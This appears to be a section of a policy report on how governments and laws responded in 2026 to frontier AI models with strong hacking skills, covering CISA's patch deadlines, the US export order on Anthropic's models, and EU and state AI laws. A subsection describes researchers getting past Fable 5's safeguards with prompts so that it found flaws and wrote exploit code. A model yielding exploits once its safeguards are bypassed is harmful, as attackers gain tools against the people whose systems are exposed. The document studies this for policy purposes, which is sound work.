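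It is hard to tell whether any of this made organisations start sooner. The Aurora warning of 2007 is a reason for caution, because it reached the right people and most of them still stopped well short of the hardware fix. The British government could check fairly easily whether its letter had any effect by publishing how many organisations joined Early Warning in the weeks before and after 15 April. A jump would show that companies had read the letter, but not that they had replaced old equipment.

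Governments also need to learn about new capabilities early so they can warn people. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* describes an agreement under which AISI and its Australian counterpart share what they learn about frontier models, including how attackers could use them, and may exchange staff. The agreement helps only if one of the two institutes gets to test the model.

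### CISA's three-day deadline

On 10 June CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which tells American federal agencies to fix their riskiest flaws quickly and lets them put off the rest. Agencies have three calendar days to fix equipment with the most serious flaws, disable it or take it off the internet, according to a Reuters report by Satter (2026), *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*. CISA issued the directive partly because hackers were using AI. CyberScoop adds that the directive reflects an executive order on AI that President Trump had signed the week before.

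An agency has to ask four questions about each flaw:

- Can someone reach the affected system from the internet?
- Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used?
- Can an attacker automate the exploit?
- How much control over the system would the attacker gain?

Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on 'highest risk' vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the three-day deadline applies when a flaw meets at least three of the four criteria. CyberScoop gives the example of a flaw that meets all four, for which the agency must also check whether attackers have already broken in.

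Federal deadlines had averaged two to three weeks. IAPS cites an average of 20 hours between a flaw's disclosure and its first use by attackers. At that speed, an agency that takes two weeks to fix a flaw is open to attack for about 13 days, and one that takes three days is open for just over two. This assumes that the three days start at disclosure, but even with a later start, the new deadline would be a large improvement over the old average.

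The directive is meant to offset the work of these faster fixes by reducing other work. CISA analysed one civilian agency and found that 1% of its flaws would need attention within three days, while more than 60% could wait for the next regular update. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, hoped that agencies would have no extra work overall.

Australia's ASD had suggested almost the opposite in April, because attackers can chain minor flaws together. If AI models become good at this, some of the 6,000 deferred flaws will be more dangerous than they look individually. CISA's approach is more realistic for an understaffed agency, but it depends partly on a catalogue of flaws that attackers have already used, so it offers little protection against a new zero-day. The accompanying guidance doesn't cover flaws without a patch or flaws that attackers use before CISA lists them.

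Tod Beardsley, who used to run the CISA section responsible for the catalogue, welcomed the clearer rules but remained "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could meet a three-day deadline. The agencies had 180 days, until 7 December, to start meeting the new timelines, so there was little to measure when AISI published its Zero Energy result on 1 December.

An order in October shows that CISA will demand fast repairs, but not that agencies have become faster. *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on Tuesday 27 October that agencies had until that Thursday to deal with flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. Beardsley notes that before the directive existed, CISA had occasionally set deadlines of one day or seven days, so the short deadline is not itself evidence that the directive is working. To show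 that agencies have become faster, CISA would have to publish the share of flaws with a three-day deadline that agencies fixed on time, and compare it with their record under the old deadlines.

CISA's directive binds only federal agencies, but water companies and hospitals can adopt the method voluntarily.

### The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work. Three days later, at 5:21 pm Eastern Time, Anthropic received a letter signed by the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick.

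Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Formally, the company needed a licence before it could give any of them access. Because it had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

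Lutnick gave a reason in his letter, warning that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn. Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specific details of the government's concern. The two accounts can both be true, since Lutnick could name the danger without giving evidence for it.

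The order was much broader than this reason required. It shut out a hospital in Ottawa as well as an intelligence officer in Moscow. Anthropic already barred Chinese firms from all its models, so much of the order's added effect was to ban everyone else. One argument for a broad ban is that foreign spies could use false identities, but they could also use an American identity to get past a nationality check.

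Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the worldwide licence requirement unprecedented. The law firm also notes that the department had previously advised companies that using software remotely was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

#### The bypass behind it

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order came after the government learned of a report by researchers at Amazon. The researchers had used prompts to get past Fable 5's safeguards, and the model then identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

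When Anthropic repeated the work with weaker models, several of them, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models it tried could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. If these results are right, an attacker who used the bypass gained nothing that wasn't already available elsewhere.

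A bypass of Anthropic's filters could succeed and still be harmless, partly because of how the filters were set. They blocked dangerous requests, such as building a chain of exploits, but also many that were probably innocent, and someone who gets slightly past such filters reaches the innocent requests first. A universal jailbreak, which opens up a whole class of dangerous tasks, would be much more serious, but testers had not found one for Fable 5.

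Anthropic ran these comparisons itself and wanted its product back on the market. The government could also reasonably worry that people who had found one way past the safeguards would find a worse one, and nobody could have ruled that out on the evening of 12 June. That risk is a decent argument for a brief pause while officials checked the report, but a weaker one for keeping a consumer product offline for more than two weeks, particularly if Haiku could do the same thing.

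The administration blamed Anthropic for the export controls. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* also quotes a former Trump official who feared the controls would be hard to remove if Anthropic kept brushing off the government's concerns. Anthropic thought the order was a misunderstanding. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law.

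The government had not published the order, Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted, so outsiders had trouble judging who was right. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked Lutnick for his legal authority, technical evaluations and criteria, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, S&P Global reports.

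Anthropic has since proposed that the industry score each bypass on how much capability it adds to what other tools offer, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the June bypass would score close to zero on added capability. If a scale like this had already been in place, the two sides could at least have argued about a specific score, though they would still have needed someone other than Anthropic to assign it.

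#### How it ended, and what it achieved

The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 after deciding that suitable safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The exemption also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. Fable 5 stayed unavailable to customers until 1 July, the day after the government lifted the controls on both models. Lutnick wrote on X that officials had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026).

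By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

The order was the only one of these measures aimed directly at keeping the capability from attackers, and it lasted 18 days. Even if attackers had no other way to get the capability, that would have cut the seven months of exposure in the timing example to about 6.4. The real benefit was probably smaller, because GPT-5.5 stayed on sale throughout. On 16 June, four days into the suspension, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that no American order could switch off, though it was much worse than Mythos Preview at building exploits.

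The order also affected defenders, because Glasswing partners could not use Mythos 5 for two weeks or more. They presumably still had Mythos Preview, since the order did not affect Anthropic's older models. There is no public record of the order preventing an attack or causing a break-in.

Anthropic promised the government that it would give designated agencies earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, lend them technical staff and computing power, and tell them quickly about serious bypasses. Some of this was not new. American officials had tested Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, and Anthropic had worked with them on such tests for nearly two years. The order may have sped up this cooperation, which would have continued without it.

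### Governments that want access for themselves

Canada sought access to Mythos Preview through its Cyber Centre in June, and US agencies reportedly sought it as well. A government can use a model like this to search its own systems for flaws, including ones no software vendor would look for, or to learn what attackers will soon be able to do. It could also use the model to attack other countries, and outsiders would be unlikely to find out.

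The White House reportedly opposed Anthropic's plan to let more organisations into Glasswing, though Anthropic's account of its dealings with the government doesn't mention this. The company still announced about 150 new members on 2 June. The government's influence is much better documented after the June order. At the end of that month, Anthropic was still "coordinating" with officials over which American and foreign partners could have Mythos 5.

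Other developers had begun to accept similar arrangements. Mayer Brown reports that on 26 June another company, at the government's request, released its new models first to a small group of partners, and told the government who the partners were. The company described this as a short-term step.

#### The argument about dependence

Governments outside the United States have less influence over these companies. Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, argue that the June order revealed a weakness in the defences of America's allies. Countries increasingly need the best models to protect their networks, but the United States and China hold about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run them. Washington showed it could cut off an ally within days, without publishing any criteria. Attackers can download open-weight models or misuse ordinary commercial accounts, so an ally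 could lose its best defensive tools and still face attackers with models nearly as good.

Woodward and Rogoyski think almost no country could realistically build its own frontier model. They cite an estimate that the cost of the final training run for a leading model has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws roughly 5 megawatts, and a single training cluster at a leading company needs 25 to 35 times as much. A country that spent heavily could still end up with a model a year behind the ones its enemies might have.

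Woodward and Rogoyski recommend a cheaper approach. A government should use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, keep an open-weight model on its own machines as a fallback, and practise switching over. Running the fallback would take substantial hardware, since the developer of Kimi K3 recommends at least 64 specialised chips. The two estimate that this national capacity would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. They also want allies to negotiate guarantees of access, with advance consultation and exemptions for defenders.

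Some compare relying on another country's AI models to relying on its satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny its GPS signal to others in a crisis, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the US. In June, France's president similarly warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

How worried an ally should be depends on how much defence it loses without the model. Like the companies left outside Glasswing, it probably loses little protection for software it buys and more for systems it wrote itself, such as an old benefits database. Axios reports that the sudden withdrawal stunted allies' cyber capabilities, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

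Woodward and Rogoyski concede that most successful break-ins still exploit basic failings. They think a country short of money would almost certainly gain more from fixing those than from training a model, and they say the danger from dependence grows with the models' abilities. These points make their case for a cheap fallback stronger than their case for alarm. A government with a good open-weight model would at least match criminals using the same model, though it would still be behind a hostile state with a better one.

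The June order may also be a one-off, since it ended quickly and annoyed many customers, but Woodward and Rogoyski argue that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown they have it. The arrangement with a second developer on 26 June partly supports their view, although that company agreed to a request and nobody cut off a model already in use.

An ally can lose access to a model without any order from Washington. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. Asked about this in Parliament, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, agreed that AI posed risks to national security but said it could also help keep people safer, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. His answer did not address the practical problem, which is that AISI can warn British companies about a model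 only if the developer lets it run the tests. A promise of access from the US government would not oblige Anthropic to provide it.

### The British response at the end of the year

On 30 November, the day before AISI published its Zero Energy result, Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* confirms that AISI had briefed him by letter and that AI will top the agenda when Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027.

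But the letter was mainly about keeping control of AI, not about hacking. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quotes the letter's warning that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". AISI said it was "highly uncertain" about this. The concern was that companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. The institute had finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra by 13 November, so ministers may well have known the Zero Energy result, but it was not the reason Burnham gave for going to the G20.

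Burnham had a more immediate reason to think about cyber security. The week before, an attack had forced services offline at the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions. He said the attack's speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI tools, though the investigation was still under way. He ordered an expert review of the attack and a rapid review of every department's defences.

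The government had also set aside £500 million, on top of £200 million from an earlier spending review, to test frontier AI, build AI-powered defences and protect schools, hospitals and councils. It promised to pass a cyber security bill and planned to publish a National Cyber Action Plan on 9 December.

These domestic measures could speed up repairs, where many public bodies most need help. A council with an unsupported payroll system already knows it should replace the system but may lack the money. The benefit of the £500 million will depend on how much of it pays for replacements and how soon. If an open-weight model matches Astra in the first half of 2027, a department that spends the spring reviewing its defences will have little time left to fix them, though it could disconnect its most exposed systems during the review.

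The DWP attack also makes it hard to attribute the reviews to the demonstrations. Burnham announced the reviews eight months after the open letter urged businesses to act, and after attackers had taken a ministry's services offline. The funding for AISI's testing is more clearly a response to what frontier models can do.

At the G20, Burnham wants a "Manchester Compact" built on four principles. People should be able to tell when an AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check their work. The public should benefit from AI, and bad actors should not get hold of it. AISI was to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, and Burnham offered AISI's expertise to other countries.

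Keeping the technology from bad actors would address the agencies' fear that attackers will soon have equally capable models. The G20 at least has the right members for this, since it includes China, whose companies make the leading open-weight models. But the leaders' summit is not until November 2027, and by then a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra may have been available for anyone to download for six months or more. Burnham said that the world could not wait for the summit. For 2027, he was mostly relying on companies to honour his request to be open with AISI.

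## What the law can reach before a release

Laws on advanced AI in the European Union and some American states impose duties on a developer when it takes a particular step, such as training a large model, using it inside the company, giving outsiders access or putting it on sale. None of them requires a licence before release. Whether a law applied on 7 April 2026 therefore depends on which step triggers it. On that day, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview was dangerous and gave it to about 50 organisations, but did not sell it to the public.

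| Law or promise | What starts the duties | Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Placing a model on the EU market, which may include some internal use | Disputed |
| California's SB 53 | Training, internal use, and access for third parties | Covered |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developing, deploying or operating a model in New York | Not yet in force |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Much the same events as in California, with yearly audits from 2028 | Not yet law |
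| AISI's testing agreements | The developer's consent | AISI tested it |
| US Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | A planned release to trusted partners | Not yet signed |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Training and deployment | Not yet signed |

### The European Union

The EU AI Act sets extra duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model normally falls into this group because its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, but the European Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, such as its test results. *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, a note by the law firm CMS, says there is "little doubt" that Mythos Preview belongs in the group, partly because the Act's introductory recitals mention offensive cyber capabilities.

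But the duties fall on a "provider", which, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, means someone who develops a model and places it on the market. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* quotes the Act's definition of making a model available, which covers supplying it commercially, even free of charge. The definition sets no minimum number of customers, so supplying fifty organisations is enough, and Anthropic's free credits make no difference.

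Whether Mythos Preview was on the *EU* market is disputed. The named partners were all American, but Anthropic did not name the other 40 or so organisations. If one of them was in Munich, or an American partner let its Dublin office use the model, Anthropic would struggle to argue that it had supplied nothing in the EU. If every user was in the United States, the question is harder. The Act also covers some cases in which people in the EU use an AI system's output. CMS thinks it unclear whether this would cover a model that is blocked in Europe but used to hack European computers. A bug report that Anthropic sends to a maintainer in Europe raises a similar question.

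CMS suggests Anthropic could probably rely on an exemption for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but CMS thinks Glasswing probably wasn't such a test. That reading seems generous to Anthropic, because the partners were using the model to repair software they sell and would pay by the token once the credits ran out. That looks more like ordinary use than testing.

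#### Notice, and models that stay in-house

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of discovering that its model has reached the computing threshold, according to *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The provider may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. Developers know how much computing power they are using, so this notice could arrive well before a release. Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) reports that the Commission considers a model's life to begin with its large pre-training run, which also favours early notice. However, a developer with no plans to sell in Europe can argue that it is not a provider and has no obligations to the Commission.

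Anthropic has also signed the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. CMS says signatories must finish a full risk assessment two weeks before they place a model on the EU market, and may go ahead only if the risk is acceptable. This is the closest the EU comes to a check before release, but it depends on the same disputed event, the model's placement on the market.

*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) calls it "an open question" whether the Act covers a model that never leaves the company. The Commission's guidelines count internal use as placing a model on the market when the use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that screens customers' requests would probably qualify, while one that only helps researchers design its successor might not. The Act also exempts models developed and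 used solely for scientific research, and Pistillo stresses that this exemption is complex. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* notes that the guidelines are not binding, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

The July break-in at Hugging Face makes this a practical question. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. A law that applies only once a model is sold would not cover that model, even though it had already harmed another company.

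#### The powers since August

The Commission had no power to enforce these duties in April. Since 2 August 2026, according to ComplianceHub's *EU AI Act GPAI Enforcement* (2026), it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order changes, restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market, and impose fines. A fine can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, which is $600 million for a company with $20 billion in sales. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses to let it evaluate a model.

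There is little sign so far that these powers have had much effect. Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to Mythos in late May. The American restrictions on foreigners' access complicated the negotiations, which took months, but ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September. It did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). A Commission spokesman credited "constructive engagement", which doesn't suggest a legal demand, although the prospect of fines may have helped.

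### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which was in force in April, is much clearer and sets separate duties for different stages. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks, including those from its internal use of its models. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its internal-use assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). Both duties apply even to models the company never releases.

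The company must also publish a report on each new model. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), the report is due before the company makes the model available to third parties. Glasswing's outside members are third parties, so the report on Mythos Preview was due by 7 April even though the public couldn't buy the model. Anthropic's 244-page model card may well have satisfied the requirement.

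SB 53 does not count access as deployment if the developer gives it mainly for developing or evaluating the model. This exception could have covered Anthropic's early-access customers in March, depending on what they were doing. It would be much harder to apply to Glasswing, whose purpose was to fix other software.

SB 53 is weaker as an early warning. Developers send their summaries on internal use to an emergency office, and the California Legislature's *SB 53* exempts those summaries from the state's public records law. A developer that discovers a dangerous capability the day after it files could wait three months to report it. If open-weight models catch up in four months, that wait would use up most of the time for repairs. CMS points out that the law also doesn't forbid the release of a dangerous model. Its highest fine is $1 million per violation, a hundredth of what Anthropic offered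 Glasswing members in credits.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations that are "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York", according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk. A model does not have to be sold to be covered. If Anthropic repeated the Glasswing launch next year, and JPMorganChase used the new model at its New York headquarters, the Act would very probably apply. It is less clear whether the Act would apply to a developer in another state whose only link to New York is an employee there who uses the model remotely. The words "in part" favour coverage, but no court has had the chance to decide.

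New York weakened the Act before it took effect. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the legislature cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The extra duties now apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the same threshold as in California. A new office within the state's financial regulator will administer the Act.

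Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July, and most of it also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that a developer's framework must cover the risks of internal use and explain how the company protects the weights of unreleased models. The second requirement is particularly relevant to a withheld model, because theft of the weights could suddenly end the defenders' head start.

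Illinois is also the only one of the three states to require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Auditors will check once a year whether a company complies with the law. They could catch a developer that ignored its own framework, but an audit might take place 11 months after a demonstration, and open-weight developers will probably have matched the model by then.

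All three laws face opposition from the federal government. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered too burdensome (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). In March 2026 the White House proposed that federal standards override those laws. Neither step repeals a state law, which would take a court or Congress.

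### Testing by agreement

Britain has AISI's testers but no law that obliges a developer to give them access to its models. Farrell (2026) notes in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* that AISI published its results on Mythos Preview within six days of the announcement, while European authorities could see almost nothing of the model. AISI got access faster with Anthropic's consent than the EU did through the law, but relying on consent left AISI with no remedy when Anthropic reportedly did not give it Mythos 5.1.

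The British government's AI update of September 2026 listed no bill on frontier AI. Burnham's promises of 30 November included a cyber security bill, but he still asked, rather than required, developers to be open with AISI.

Early testing also doesn't guarantee an early public warning. AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra four days before the launch, but most of the companies at risk could not learn the results until two weeks after the launch.

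The American government has its own voluntary scheme under Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models' cyber skills are advanced enough for the scheme to cover them. Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners".

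This timing suits the test case better than that of any of the statutes, because it is counted from restricted access rather than public sale. Applied to Mythos Preview, it would have let officials start testing on 8 March, more than two weeks before the leak. But the order rules out any mandatory licence or preclearance, and a developer can decline. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also warns that the government may define the covered models too narrowly or have too little time to find the risks. The export controls on Anthropic's models came ten days after the order, so a company may doubt how voluntary the arrangement is.

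An earlier draft had asked for 90 days. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that Trump put off signing that version after objections from the industry and from his former AI adviser David Sacks. The administration then worked out a framework with developers but did not publish it, so outsiders can't tell what the companies agreed to. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to Trump asking him to publish it.

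The White House Accord of 29 September is a one-page public document. In it, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI promised to monitor their models during training and deployment for dangerous skills, including hacking, and to keep them from breaking into other systems. Each also promised to have an internal team check these controls, an outside auditor or evaluator assess them, and an independent board committee oversee the work.

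Because the promises begin with training, they cover a model long before anyone outside the company can use it. They do not include telling a cyber agency about a dangerous result or delaying a release. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common auditor or test method, so two companies could pass quite different audits. The accord is not a law, but its signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A separate federal task force, announced on 4 October, is due to report on AI's risks by about the start of February 2027.

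### Should duties begin at the demonstration?

A law could instead impose duties on a developer once the developer has evidence that its model can carry out a serious attack. The developer would have to tell a national cyber agency within days and let an independent body test the model, whether or not it planned a release.

The main argument for requiring notice at discovery is that it gives agencies more time to act. OpenAI concluded on 6 August that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and it began releasing the model on 3 September. A notice due at release would have arrived four weeks later than one due at discovery. The gap can be much longer. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before the public did. An agency notified privately could prepare its advice and warn the operators that take longest to make repairs, while avoiding most of the harms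 of publication.

Independent testing would also help agencies decide how seriously to take a company's claim. In April, Ireland's NCSC had only Anthropic's own material to rely on. Farrell wants to combine AISI's technical skill with the EU's enforcement power, which would give testers a way to get access when a developer refuses it.

The first objection to a duty to notify is that developers could avoid it. A company could stop publishing results if publication triggered the duty, and it could skip the test or run it badly if an internal result did. Mythos Preview kept improving on AISI's range up to the limit of 100 million tokens, so a developer that stopped the test at 10 million could truthfully report a weaker result. A better law would require thorough tests of every model above a certain training size, with the duty to notify depending on the results. Publishing would then create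 no extra legal duty, and a company could not avoid the duty to notify by choosing not to test.

It is also hard to say which results should count. Computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to hacking skill, partly because it doesn't account for the software around a model. A test of skill measures the danger more directly but is harder to write into law. For example, OpenAI's Critical level depends on words such as "many" and "hardened", which people can interpret differently.

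Even a simple pass mark can miss a capable model. Suppose a developer must notify an agency if its model finishes AISI's 32-step range at least once in ten attempts. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing all ten (0.9¹⁰), in which case the developer wouldn't have to notify the agency, yet an attacker could run the model a hundred times. A pass mark also goes out of date. By late July four models on general sale had finished that range, so the agency would have received notices about ordinary commercial products. The NSA can update its classified tests as models improve, and developers can't easily train a model to pass or fail them. But a company has little means of checking a decision it disagrees with.

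Industry's objection to delay is a strong argument against a long waiting period but a weak one against requiring notice, because sending a notice need not delay anything. If rivals will match a model in four months whatever happens, withholding it from trusted partners for 90 days uses up about three quarters of the defenders' head start, while the 30 days in the signed order use up a quarter. Notice does carry a security risk, because a government database of dangerous capabilities would attract spies, as the Congressional Research Service warns about the federal scheme. A developer can limit the damage from a leak by describing what the model can do without including the unpatched flaws.

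A national law would also leave gaps abroad. The Dutch NCSC would not see a report made to an American agency unless the US government shared it. Chinese developers of open-weight models would probably not report an unreleased model to a Western agency, and the EU's claim to jurisdiction over them is strongest only once they supply the model in Europe. By then anyone can download it, and an order to withdraw it would not remove the copies people already have.
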